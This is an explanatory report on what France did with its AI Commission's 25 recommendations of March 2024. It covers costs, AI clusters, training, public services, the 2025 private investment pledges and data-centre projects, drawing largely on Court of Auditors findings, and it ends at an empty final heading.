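# What France did with its AI Commission's report: government measures after March 2024

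## What did the AI Commission recommend, and what was already under way?

France's Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, or AI Commission, was a panel of fifteen experts that advised the government on artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2023 to March 2024. Élisabeth Borne, then Prime Minister, announced its creation, and the panel handed its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from CASD, a French centre for secure access to research data. Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, led the panel. It is hard to determine what the state did with the panel's 25 recommendations, largely because France already had an AI programme running when the report arrived.

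The government had asked for operational, realistic and ambitious proposals to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". According to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, *AI* (2024), the panel met in weekly plenary sessions, held some 600 hearings, and ran a public consultation on the Agora app that drew 7,000 contributors. Members sat in a personal capacity, though several worked for companies with a stake in the outcome. Arthur Mensch ran the French model developer Mistral AI, and Yann Le Cun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. A majority of the members supported the final text.

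The AI Commission could not spend money or make rules, and its recommendations were not binding. It named one or more ministries to lead on each recommendation, but those ministries did not have to act. It also asked for a new national strategy by the end of June 2024, with a review at least once a year after that.

### The 25 recommendations

Eleven of the commission's 25 recommendations concern research, training, work and public services. They would cost about €12 billion over five years, and nearly half of that would go to the state's own digital teams and infrastructure.

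| No. | Recommendation, in short | Public cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold public debates and raise awareness of AI | 10 |
| 2 | Study AI's effects on the number and quality of jobs | 5 |
| 3 | Give employers and workers a joint say in how AI enters the workplace | 0 |
| 6 | Bring AI into all higher-education courses and introduce it in secondary schools | 1,200 |
| 7 | Invest in continuing vocational training | 200 |
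| 8 | Train creative professions in AI | 20 |
| 9 | Strengthen the state's digital capacity and transform public services | 5,500 |
| 10 | Share health data and good practice to improve care | 3,000 |
| 11 | Try out and evaluate AI tools in schools | 1,000 |
| 18 | Attract and keep world-class talent | 10 |
| 19 | Adopt an "AI exception" for public research | 1,025 |

The last line needs a caveat because the official English list gives Nos. 18 and 19 identical wording, about talent, and omits the "AI exception", one of the commission's headline proposals. The exception almost certainly belongs at No. 19, since the €1,025 million figure fits it far better than a second recruitment drive. The proposal was to test lighter administration for AI researchers (with promised response times, for instance), raise their pay, let them work part-time for companies, and possibly double public resources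 for AI research.

Five recommendations on money, computing power and companies come to about €15 billion, more than half the bill.

| No. | Recommendation, in short | Public cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Invest massively in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 |
| 13 | Speed up a European chip industry suited to AI | 7,700 |
| 14 | Make France and Europe a major centre of computing power | 1,000 |
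| 20 | Spread AI tools through the economy, favouring European products | 2,600 |
| 21 | Help culture and the media to use AI | 60 |

In recommendation No. 12, the commission called for a €10 billion "France & AI" fund and a lasting shift of household savings towards innovation, for example through the taxation of life insurance. In No. 14, it proposed a joint European order for private computing power, public guarantees of use for new computing centres, and a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France for AI research.

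The remaining nine, on evaluation, data and governance, cost less than €0.5 billion between them.

| No. | Recommendation, in short | Public cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support open AI systems and outside inspection of them | 0 |
| 5 | Make AI's environmental impact transparent and fund low-impact models | 100 |
| 15 | Change the approach to personal data to favour innovation | 16 |
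| 16 | Build infrastructure linking AI developers with holders of cultural data | 35 |
| 17 | Apply the European Union's transparency rules for AI | 0 |
| 22 | Launch a diplomatic initiative for global AI governance | 300 |
| 23 | Set up strong national governance of AI | 5 |
| 24 | Build a public and private system for evaluating AI | 15 |
| 25 | Anticipate market concentration in AI | 0 |

The AI Commission recommended abolishing some prior authorisations for access to health data and adding innovation to the mandate of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. It also called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. It argued against making a single French authority solely responsible for applying the European Union's AI Act, because regulators in each sector would then learn less about AI.

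### What the €5 billion a year would buy

The AI Commission estimated that its recommendations would cost around €5 billion of public money a year for five years, and put the total at €27 billion. The individual items add up to €27.4 billion, or about €5.5 billion a year. In the Commission's breakdown, 45% goes to technological and industrial investment, 35% to AI in public services, health and schools, 10% to spreading AI through the economy, 9% to training, research and public awareness, and 1% to governance.

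This sum excludes most of the €10 billion fund, which would have combined private equity from companies with public support. The whole of No. 12 accounts for only €3.6 billion.

The money is also spread very unevenly. Recommendations 13 (chips) and 9 (the state's digital capacity) make up almost half the total, while ten of the 25 recommendations together cost €61 million, or 0.2% of the total. A government could therefore carry out many of the recommendations at very little cost.

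OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) records a hearing that Parliament's science and technology office held two weeks after the report came out. Aghion told members that France had so far put about €3 billion of public money into AI over eight years. The commission's proposal thus meant spending roughly thirteen times as much per year as before. Aghion called the proposal realistic because it came to 0.3% of public spending. He expected public spending to grow by more than €200 billion in five years anyway, so he said the state only had to choose what should grow fastest. Senator Christine Lavarde raised concerns about the sustainability of public finances, and Senator David Ros pointed to cuts that the government had announced in research and higher education.

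### The strategy already in place

France's national AI strategy predates the AI Commission. Macron launched it in March 2018 after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The best public account of the strategy is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes), the independent body that audits French public spending.

The first phase of France's national AI strategy ran from 2018 to 2022 and mainly funded research. The stated aim of the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, was to spread AI through the economy, but 65% of its budget was for research and higher education and 1% was for helping companies adopt AI. Macron announced a third phase around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about seven months later than the AI Commission had wanted a new strategy. Its priorities are computing power, talent, wider use of AI, and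 trustworthy AI.

All state funding for the second phase comes from France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan. The money is *programmed* when the state sets it aside in a budget, *committed* when the state legally promises it to a recipient, and *paid* when it is transferred. There can be long gaps between these stages. For example, any France 2030 investment decision above €15 million needs approval from the plan's executive committee and then from the Prime Minister, which takes several months.

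In November 2021 the government announced €1.5 billion of state money for the second phase of the national AI strategy, and it finally programmed €1,055 million. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €830 million and paid €289 million. The Court of Auditors reported a spending rate of 35%, which is the share of committed money that had been paid; as a share of programmed money, the rate is 27%. Across all of France 2030, including projects outside the national AI strategy, the state had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024.

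Official totals seldom specify which stage of funding they cover, such as money programmed or money committed. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the press kit for the third phase from the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, puts investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. Audited figures for the first two phases show about €2.1 billion committed by mid-2025. They reach €2.6 billion only if they include everything the state programmed, including €255 million from the first phase that it never committed. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check which stage each total covers.

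### Why credit is hard to assign

The government announced the second phase of its AI strategy in November 2021, almost two years before the AI Commission was set up. The announcement included the AI clusters (nine university-led centres for research and training) and a national research programme in AI. A skills scheme, Compétences et métiers d'avenir ("skills and jobs of the future"), followed a month later. All three fit recommendations that the Commission made in 2024, and the Commission knew about the clusters, which it called "imminent". The state first committed money to the clusters in November 2024, so they can look like a result of the Commission's report, although the government had decided on them three years earlier.

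Some measures in the second-phase budget came after the Commission's report. The government announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, only on 31 January 2025. AI Faculty France, a scheme for research chairs, dates from May 2024.

The date a measure was first announced is therefore a better guide to the report's influence than the phase or the payment, but it cannot prove that influence. A measure announced after March 2024 may have been prompted more by the European Union, or by the reaction to ChatGPT, which had already led the state to move money towards generative AI in 2023.

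### Who has checked the results

The Court of Auditors opened its audit in February 2025 and gathered evidence from March to May. It examined about twenty public bodies and interviewed some fifty people in depth. For each of the first two phases, it compared aims, funding, management and results. It sent its provisional findings to the bodies concerned for reply, held hearings in September, and published in November 2025.

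The audit's spending figures stop at 30 June 2025. Much of its budget data came from the officials who run the strategy, and their figures did not always agree. For the first phase, the officials struggled to reconstruct reliable accounts. Many second-phase schemes had started too late for anyone to judge their lasting effects.

The Court of Auditors' audit of the national AI strategy made only scattered remarks on the AI Commission's 25 recommendations and did not assess how far each had been carried out. It noted that the state did not adopt the shift in savings or the €10 billion fund, although Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is to support the AI sector with the same amount by 2029. The Court did assess progress on two older sets of recommendations. About a third of Villani's from 2018 still largely awaited action in 2025. Of the Court's own seven from 2023, the state had carried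 out four, partly carried out two and ignored one.

A search found no official or independent follow-up that scores all 25 of the Commission's recommendations. Other official reviews cover different subjects. In late 2024, the deputy Sabatou and other members of Parliament's science and technology office compared the French strategy with nearly 20 others and made 18 recommendations of their own. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI in public administration for three state inspectorates. Their team included Louis-Charles Viossat, who had been a rapporteur for the AI Commission. The Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, has examined AI in companies.

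The verdicts on individual recommendations in the following sections are therefore an editorial reading of the public evidence, and nobody in government has endorsed them. Many of the 25 have no target or deadline (how much computing power makes a "major centre"?), so the fair test is usually the specific proposals behind the title. Four labels describe what happened:

- *Carried out*: the state has done in substance what the panel asked, and the evidence goes beyond an announcement, such as a rule in force, a working institution or committed money.
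- *Partly carried out*: the state has acted on some of the recommendation, on a much smaller scale, or by a different route.
- *Not carried out*: the state rejected the recommendation, dropped it, never took it up, or has so far only announced a measure.
- *Already under way*: the state had planned the matching measure before March 2024. This label concerns origin alone, and the measure may since have grown, shrunk or stalled.

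## What became of the plans for AI clusters, training and public services?

On 21 May 2024, ten weeks after he received the AI Commission's report, Macron announced a series of measures to AI researchers, company heads and politicians at the Élysée Palace. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) reports that nine universities would share €400 million and that France would train 40,000 to 100,000 people a year in AI. The Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy, would get €10 million for debates and "cafés" on AI around the country. Macron also promised an investment fund and a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

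The government had planned the AI clusters well before the Commission's report. An international jury had chosen the nine universities that lead them from bids the universities submitted in 2023. Only the cafés and a scheme for research chairs were new.

### €360 million or €400 million?

The French government's *France 2030* (2024), a press release issued the day after the speech, gives €360 million for the clusters. Brussels Signal's *Macron pledges to make France the leader in AI* (2024) and Euronews give €400 million. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes €40 million for research chairs, a scheme that the Court of Auditors lists as "AI Cluster chairs" and dates to the same month, but neither the government nor the press said so. The safer figure is €360 million, because the state later committed that amount.

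The grants range from €20 million to €75 million. The last column gives the private money in each cluster's financing plan as a share of its state grant.

| Cluster | Lead institution | Main fields | State grant (€ million) | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres (PSL) | Health, society, digital humanities | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Université Grenoble Alpes | Systems, energy, industry | 70 | 36% |
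| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, with HEC Paris | Economics, management, engineering | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | Law, ethics, biosciences | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | Human–AI interaction, materials, health | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | Physics, cancer care | 20 | 220% |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | Aeronautics, transport | 20 | 20% |
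| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, environment | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | Cybersecurity, environment | 20 | 45% |

The nine cluster plans include about €210 million of private money. The state had asked for at least 20% from companies, and the Court of Auditors took the planned contributions as a sign of real demand. More than 40% of the private money comes from two clusters, Paris-Saclay and Côte d'Azur, which hold only 11% of the state grants. No public figures show how much companies have since paid.

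Only two of the nine clusters, ENACT and SequoIA, are new, and they share €50 million. Of the rest, four were already state-backed AI institutes (known as 3IA) in the first phase of the national AI strategy, and three had developed outside that scheme.

### Three years from announcement to money

The state opened the competition for the clusters in June 2023, nineteen months after it first announced them. That month, the French government (2023) promised €500 million for five to ten clusters. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*, from the research funding agency ANR, describes the selection and gives its calendar. The four existing institutes went straight to full bids, and all four won. Of the sixteen other applicants that sent letters of intent, eight reached the full-bid stage and five won.

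While selecting the AI clusters, the state cut their budget to €360 million and their term from seven years to five. The original budget was €500 million according to ANR and €450 million according to the Court of Auditors, so the cut was 28% or 20%. The Commission's report played no part in the cut, because the state had already asked the remaining bidders to revise their plans in response to it on 5 March 2024, eight days before Macron received the report.

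The cut mostly shortened the funding period. The reduced budget of €360 million over five years comes to €72 million a year, compared with €64 million or €71 million a year under the earlier seven-year budgets. Even so, the Court found that the renegotiation had disrupted the selection and narrowed the scope of the projects.

The jury finished in April 2024 and Macron named the winners in May. Research Professional News (2024) quoted him as saying that recruitment at the clusters "has to happen very quickly". The state committed the money only on 4 November, more than five months after the announcement, when the Prime Minister signed the funding decision. The Court of Auditors accepted that careful vetting explained part of the delay, but it also blamed France 2030's layers of approval and the habit of saving political confirmation for annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair. During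 the delay, the state gave the four older institutes bridging funding.

The delay came before the state committed the money, and things moved faster afterwards. Sorbonne Université inaugurated its cluster on 1 April 2025, according to Science|Business' *France has committed €360 million to nine AI clusters*. Université PSL's *IA Cluster* gives September 2025 as the launch date for the largest cluster. By 30 June 2025 the state had paid €61.2 million, or 17% of the total, which is not slow for five-year grants that were eight months old.

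### How many people will the clusters train?

The universities concerned trained 39,200 people in AI in 2023 and should train 101,600 a year by 2030, according to the Court of Auditors' audit. These figures show that Macron's training target, which the press reported as a range, is a rise from the lower number to the higher one.

| Level | 2023 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor | 9,000 | 34,000 |
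| Master | 21,000 | 45,000 |
| Doctorate | 2,200 | 3,600 |
| Continuing education | 7,000 | 19,000 |
| Total | 39,200 | 101,600 |

Bachelor's students make up the largest share of the increase. The number of doctorates, which supply future researchers and lecturers, would grow by less than two thirds, while the total would grow by a factor of 2.6. Plans for individual clusters can be much more modest. Toulouse planned 19 new chairs and 450 trained specialists a year, according to News Tank's *IA Cluster* (2024).

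ANR was due to measure the clusters' first results in 2026, but a search in early December 2026 found none published. The clusters can explain little of France's rise from 13th to 5th place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, because they had no committed money until November 2024.

### Temporary posts and postponed chairs

The Court of Auditors' main objection to the clusters is that their grants mostly pay for fixed-term contracts and hourly teaching, with no guarantee that these jobs will last. A degree course needs permanent lecturers, and a university cannot recruit them on a five-year grant. It would have to move permanent posts from other subjects, which requires it to be large and plan years ahead, and then compete with company salaries for AI specialists. In 2023, the Court had already criticised the older institutes' four-year funding as too short compared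 with that of their German counterparts.

The objection is stronger because a five-year grant that starts in 2025 ends in 2030, the year in which the clusters are supposed to reach 101,600 people. The Court does credit the clusters with giving universities the central role and bringing France's AI centres under a single label. It objects to the funding method, and wants the state to stop using competitive calls and include AI in its multi-year contracts with universities instead.

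AI Faculty France, a scheme for research chairs, was meant to help make the clusters' posts last. It would pay for a chair only if the university created a permanent post. The state set aside €40 million for it, but by mid-2025 had not committed any of the money or chosen an agency to run the scheme. The clusters therefore started work without it. The state moved the chairs to the third phase of the national AI strategy, as part of a programme called Choose France for Science.

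The chairs are also the closest match to the Commission's recommendation No. 18, on attracting and keeping talent. They appeared two months after the report, so the Commission may have influenced them. No money had been committed by mid-2025, so the recommendation counts as not carried out on the latest audited figures.

### The skills programme

The second-largest training scheme, Compétences et métiers d'avenir, pays universities, schools and their partners to adapt courses to new skills. It has about €2 billion for many fields, of which the state earmarked €200 million for AI. By 30 June 2025, the scheme had committed €89 million of the AI money and paid €43.7 million.

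The scheme seems to have stalled. In May 2024 the French government said the awards to its first 14 AI projects totalled €87 million. Thirteen months later, total commitments had risen by only €2 million, and more than half the budget was still unused.

The projects aim to train 120,000 people and make another 245,000 aware of AI by 2028. The Court of Auditors could not tell how many of the 120,000 would become AI specialists and how many would learn to use AI in another profession. It also saw a high risk that the money would be scattered over small projects. Studies funded by the scheme had found large skills needs in almost every part of the economy. The Court thought this called for mass training instead of finer targeting, and it recommended ending the scheme in its present form. The government had meanwhile given the scheme a role in "Osez l'IA", its July 2025 plan for companies.

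Both the clusters and the skills programme count as *already under way*.

### AI in other degrees, schools and adult education

The AI Commission wanted AI in every higher-education course, not just in AI degrees (No. 6). Some clusters and skills projects combine AI with other subjects such as law or medicine. The Court of Auditors called the number of such projects marginal and noted that nobody tracks them closely. The Court had asked for the same change in 2023, and the state had not acted on that request either.

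A government-commissioned review of AI in university teaching reached a similar view in July 2025. It found that staff and students mostly used AI on their own initiative, without common rules. Its roughly thirty recommendations would cost an estimated €300 million to €500 million over the first five years, and the state had not budgeted for them when the Court published its audit. In June 2025, the higher-education ministry started a partnership with a large French AI company to build a chatbot for students and staff. But the Commission had asked for a change in what students learn, so No. 6 is *not carried out*.

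The national AI strategy's funding did not cover schools. The education ministry ran some programmes of its own, a few of them older than generative AI, and in June 2025 it published a framework for using AI in education. A month earlier, the ministry's inspectors had called for a large training plan for managers, an AI curriculum for all pupils and lasting funding for both.

Little had changed a year later. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), a report for the National Assembly in July 2026, described the use of AI in teaching as still largely experimental or dependent on teachers' own initiative. It found gaps in teacher training, although initial training was starting to take AI into account. It also found many separate funding schemes that did not guarantee good access to tools. The recommendation on schools (No. 11) is *partly carried out*,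 since trials and a framework exist, but on a far smaller scale than the €1 billion the Commission had in mind.

Continuing education did worse. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, planned the French Digital Skills Hub, a single platform for digital courses for adults, but dropped it for lack of money. The ministry admitted to the Court of Auditors that universities were struggling to develop AI courses for working adults, and the Court found no strategic thinking under way on the subject. The main public commitment is the clusters' target of 19,000 adult learners a year, which comes from a scheme that predates the report. No. 7 is *not carried out*, unless the online academy promised in "Osez l'IA" delivers.

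### Public debate, work and the "AI exception"

The cafés are the clearest case of the government taking up a recommendation, since Macron promised exactly the sum that the Commission had proposed for public debates. A search found no public account of how much the council spent or how many cafés it held. Some may have taken place, but recommendation No. 1 can't be labelled with confidence. In 2025 the government turned the council into a national council for AI and digital affairs. The Court of Auditors noted that the national AI strategy still had no plan for informing the public about AI's economic and social effects, and that leaders had talked more about French excellence than about disruption. It cited a February 2025 poll in which 59% of respondents feared that AI threatened their jobs and 17% expected it to make their work easier and more interesting.

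The Commission also wanted employers and workers to decide jointly how AI enters the workplace (No. 3). No new rule or national agreement to this effect was found. France already had LaborIA, a joint laboratory of the labour ministry and Inria that studies AI's effects on work, including relations between staff and management. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a pledge on trustworthy AI at work, but it does not give staff a say in these decisions.

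Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found that public employers still rarely discussed new technology with staff representatives, and recommended that every public administration do so more often. Their report, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, is the three inspectorates' review on which Garcia-Gonzalez and El Issami also worked. No. 3 is *not carried out* on this evidence, although there is little on private companies.

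The Court of Auditors did not directly assess the "AI exception", the lighter rules and better pay proposed for public researchers (No. 19). But in November 2025 it was still asking the state to set up a mission on researchers' working conditions and to make it easier to move between public research and companies, so the exception was probably not in force.

There is also no sign of the doubled research funding that the Commission had suggested. The state committed about €250 million a year to the whole national AI strategy, including research, in the first phase and €280 million a year in the second. The Court judged the sums announced for the third phase to be far lower. The main research programme, with a planned budget of €73 million, dates from 2021. It has brought in 150 new doctoral students, but its planners did not treat generative AI as a priority. No. 19 therefore also counts as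 *not carried out*.

### Public services

The Commission's second most expensive item (No. 9) was public services and the state's digital capacity. The Court of Auditors found that from 2023 the state set aside no money for transforming public services with AI. France 2030's rules did not cover the subject, and the government did not give it priority in other budgets.

Administrations did spend some money of their own. According to Letier and colleagues, DINUM, the state's central digital directorate, committed €8.7 million to AI between 2023 and 2025, ministries committed €26.2 million, and France Travail, the public employment service, committed €18.7 million. That is about €18 million a year, compared with the €1.1 billion a year the Commission wanted. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's figure also covers digital staff and infrastructure with uses beyond AI, but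 the gap is still enormous.

With so little money, DINUM looked for cheap tools that several administrations could share. One is Albert API, which gives them access to open AI models for tasks such as summarising and transcribing. More than 200 public digital products use it, making 10,000 requests a day, but the Court of Auditors found little objective evidence of its effect. An earlier experimental chatbot for advisers at France Services, the local help desks for public services, had serious problems with answer quality and with tracing its sources. The Court also criticised DINUM for building tools itself when French companies might already sell better ones.

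In February 2025 the government asked ministries to add AI to their digital plans. They were to present the results in June but did not, because the plans lacked substance. DINUM estimated that providing all public employees with secure infrastructure and basic generative AI tools, and expanding the ministries' most mature projects, would cost around €100 million a year from 2026. As of November 2025, the state had not budgeted for this.

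By April 2026, the inspectorates saw a lot of AI activity in the state but little coordination. Letier and colleagues reported that DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products in the state, with between 0 and 74 projects per ministry. Several ministries had separately built similar general-purpose assistants, and DINUM's own assistant was open to only 10,000 testers. Up to 40% of employees may use AI tools without permission, though that figure comes from a survey of local authorities and may not hold for the state as a whole.

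Some administrations got good results from AI. Staff who answer comments on the Services Publics + platform used AI document tools to cut their average reply time from 19 days to 3. Lawyers at the economic and finance ministries halved their time searching for documents. These are selected examples, and the inspectors warned that costs are hard to estimate and often exceed forecasts.

The inspectors made 13 proposals, starting with a secure general-purpose AI tool for every public employee. They also proposed shared infrastructure with multi-year funding, training for staff and managers, and contract terms that let administrations change supplier. A search up to early December 2026 found no published government response. Recommendation 9 is *partly carried out* because the state has working tools and a few measured gains but has not made the investment that was the recommendation's main aim.

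## What did the investment pledges of 2025 deliver?

On 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris AI summit, Macron announced €109 billion in private investment pledges for AI in France, four times the five-year cost of the AI Commission's proposals. By late 2026 the largest projects were still plans. Public spending also remained far below the €5 billion a year the Commission had wanted, and the state had budgeted very little for AI in its own services.

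### Who promised the €109 billion?

Macron confirmed the €109 billion on 10 February, at the end of the summit's first day. In his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he described it as private money, French and foreign, "for the years to come". It was for data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large French companies. He gave no breakdown by investor, site or year.

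The largest pledge with a known investor came from the United Arab Emirates, which announced a project in France on 6 February, according to the Tunisian site Managers. The investor is MGX, an Emirati state fund that specialises in AI. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), an investigation for a campaigning site critical of large companies, reports that MGX plans to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. That would be 28% to 46% of the total pledged. The €20 billion difference between the low and high figures is more than nine times what the state committed to its national AI strategy from 2018 to mid-2025.

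Some private projects predate the summit. The Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle counted €7 billion of AI pledges at the Choose France investment fair in May 2024, including €4 billion from Microsoft. Without a list of investors, outsiders can't tell whether the €109 billion includes some of that money.

### How much has been signed or built?

Ten months after the summit, the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to a La Tribune figure cited by Lahaye. "Secured" can't mean built or spent. If the €109 billion includes the Emirati pledge, the other investors promised at most €79 billion, so the secured money must include about €11 billion or more from that pledge for Fouju, where residents were still discussing the plans in June 2026.

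The table shows the main sites that Lahaye describes, as they stood in May 2026. Some may not belong to the €109 billion.

| Site | Investor | Sum | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, Nvidia | €30–50 billion (MGX) | 1,400 MW | Planned |
| Montereau-Fault-Yonne | Opcore (Iliad group) | €4 billion | Several hundred MW | Planned |
| Near Châteauroux | Google | Not given | 500 MW | Possible |
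| Petit-Landau, Alsace | Microsoft | Not given | Not given | Planned |
| Wissous | Amazon | €1 billion | 100 MW after expansion | Open since 2021; opponents have gone to court over the expansion |
| Lisses | Cloud HQ | Not given | 120 MW | Open since 2025 |

The Lisses data centre was the largest in France when it opened. It opened in the same year as the summit, so its owner must have decided to build it before the summit. There are no known reports of a large project being abandoned, but few projects are far enough along for a failure to be visible.

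France also promised one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of capacity for AI by the end of 2026, but it will almost certainly miss that date. The fourteen operators for which Lahaye gives figures have a little over one gigawatt at their French sites, which serves every kind of computing. The government's list of 35 sites ready for new data centres offered grid connections only from 2027. In February 2025 the government said another 5 GW of data-centre capacity was being connected, but no official count has turned up of how much has since started operating, or how much of it is for AI.

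The government has kept its promise on permits, though slowly. In February 2025 it said a forthcoming law would let large data centres become "projects of major national interest", a status that speeds up planning changes and grid connections. Parliament passed the law in April 2026. The list of sites ready for data centres has grown from 35 to 63.

New pledges have since overtaken those of 2025. In June 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank promised €45 billion for three data centres in northern France, with a combined 3.1 GW by 2031, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. Nachez found in *Choose France 2026* that this was the only firm contractual commitment in the €93 billion announced at that year's Choose France. The rest was conditional maximums and multi-year plans. Nobody has published a similar analysis of the €109 billion pledged in 2025, but the firm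 share is unlikely to be larger.

### The campus at Fouju

Fouju is a village of 650 people with an annual budget of €650,000. The campus would cost €50 billion and have eleven buildings, each 20 metres high, with 613 backup generators and 680 cooling systems. These details come from an AFP report of 5 June 2026, carried by Terra Daily as *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The backers expect to finish the first phase in 2028 and to create 300 to 500 jobs, or at least €100 million per job.

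The project was in public consultation when AFP reported on it. The regional environment authority called its scale "extraordinary" and estimated its power use at about 850 MW, below the advertised 1.4 GW. About a hundred people had held a protest picnic in late May. The mayor supported the project, partly because it would bring the village millions of euros a year, but conceded there was no plan to reuse all the waste heat. No later news of the project has turned up.

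The Fouju campus also combines private and public money. Bpifrance, a public bank, is a partner, but the size of its stake does not appear in the accounts cited here. The state also offers large data centres a tax discount of €10.50 per megawatt-hour, subject to conditions such as environmental performance. If the campus qualified and drew 850 MW all year, it would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours and save about €78 million a year. A separate discount on grid charges could save it another €42 million or so. Over five years, the two discounts would total about €600 million, more than half of what the state set aside for the second phase of its AI strategy.

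### The third phase of the national AI strategy

The government announced the third phase, which involves far less money, a few days before the €109 billion in investment pledges. The government added details at several events up to July 2025. The Court of Auditors identified which of the main amounts had appeared in earlier plans.

| Measure | Sum (€ million) | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|
| AI services from French cloud providers | 100 | France 2030's cloud strategy |
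| Public and private computing capacity | 70 | France 2030's cloud strategy |
| Research chairs (AI Faculty France) | 40 | Second phase |
| Pionniers de l'IA, for ambitious industrial projects | 100 | None identified |
| New kinds of chips and the software that links them to applications | 25 | None identified |

By this count, €210 million of the €335 million (63%) was not new money. Bpifrance and Inria run the main new scheme, Pionniers de l'IA ("AI pioneers"), which funds joint public-private projects in sectors where existing AI tools have not yet brought large gains. The projects are meant to follow the example of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

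Recommendation No. 13 is *not carried out*. The AI Commission wanted €7.7 billion for it, and the new €25 million for chips is 0.3% of that. France 2030 had also committed €50 million to a European microelectronics project and €66 million to AI in devices such as vehicles, but the state announced both before the Commission existed.

In June 2026, the government announced another €655 million for AI through France 2030, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from the deputy Antoine Valentin to the minister for AI. It is unclear how much of this money is new.

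The sum was probably prompted more by a US decision than by the Commission. That month the United States had cut foreign users off from the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. In his reply to Albertini's parliamentary question, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, economy minister Roland Lescure presented extra investment in "sovereign" AI as France's response.

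### Public supercomputers

Jean Zay, the main public supercomputer for AI research, is the clearest success in this part of the programme. Engineers extended it while keeping it running, which raised its speed from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second). €40 million came from the national AI strategy and another €5 million from Genci, the national computing agency. By June 2025 the state had paid 99% of its share, compared with 17% for the AI clusters.

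The state announced the extension in June 2023 and committed the money that December, so it was already under way when the Commission reported. The extended machine is also too small to meet demand, which the Court of Auditors put at more than five times what it can supply.

The next machine, Alice Recoque, is meant to exceed one exaflop/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s. France 2030's cloud strategy and EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, share the cost. In November 2025 the Court expected construction to finish by the end of 2026. No confirmation that the machine was in service had turned up by early December. The armed forces already have a new supercomputer, Asgard, which cost €600 million and opened in September 2025. It is classified and cut off from the internet, so civilian researchers cannot use it.

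Public machines are much smaller than the private projects. Jean Zay uses about 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of less than 3 MW, or roughly one three-hundredth of the estimate for Fouju. The Court concluded that the state can no longer pay for most of the computing that France needs, and should instead negotiate access for researchers and smaller companies to private machines that receive public support.

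That would be close to the Commission's thinking in No. 14, but the Court's account of the third phase does not mention the joint European order, the guarantees of use or the tax credit. The government instead chose ready sites, faster permits and cheaper electricity, which help data centre builders more directly than those who need to use the centres. No. 14 is *partly carried out*, through different measures.

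### Help for companies that want to use AI

IA Booster was the only scheme in the second phase that helped ordinary companies adopt AI. Bpifrance ran it for small and medium-sized firms. The state planned to spend €25 million on it but cut this to €10 million in 2023, because it preferred to back French AI start-ups whose products might spread through the economy.

Participation in the scheme fell sharply at each stage. More than 20,000 people followed its webinars and online courses, about 700 firms paid for an individual assessment of how they could use AI, and about 120 then chose a tool and planned its introduction. Bpifrance had also intended to help firms test the tool, but that stage had no funding. According to the Court of Auditors, participating firms valued the support, while the officials who coordinate the national strategy thought the results were mixed and the method could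 not be scaled up. The state did not renew the scheme's budget.

In April 2024, a month after the Commission's report, the state announced a second scheme, which offered €27 million for partnerships between suppliers and users of generative AI. It did not choose the projects until summer 2025.

"Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") followed on 1 July 2025. In the foreword to the plan, the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), the Prime Minister promised to make AI a technology that serves everyone. The plan sets these targets for 2030:

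- All large groups, 80% of small, medium-sized and mid-sized firms, and 50% of very small firms use AI. The starting point for the middle group was 13%.
- 15 million working people have had training in AI.

The measures are 300 "AI ambassadors", an online academy due by the end of 2025, state-guaranteed loans, and diagnostic assessments 40% funded by the state. The assessments continue IA Booster under another name.

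The government's AI adoption targets are hard to take at face value. In 2024 it aimed for 40% of companies with more than ten staff to use ready-made AI tools by 2030. A year later it aimed for 80% of small and medium-sized firms, without a comparable increase in money. Many firms may reach the target anyway because ordinary office software now includes AI features, but the plan would then deserve little of the credit.

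A search found no published results for "Osez l'IA" and no confirmation that the academy opened on time. The Commission's recommendation No. 20, on spreading AI through the economy with a preference for European products, was priced at €2.6 billion. It has been *partly carried out*, on a very small scale.

### The fund that did not appear

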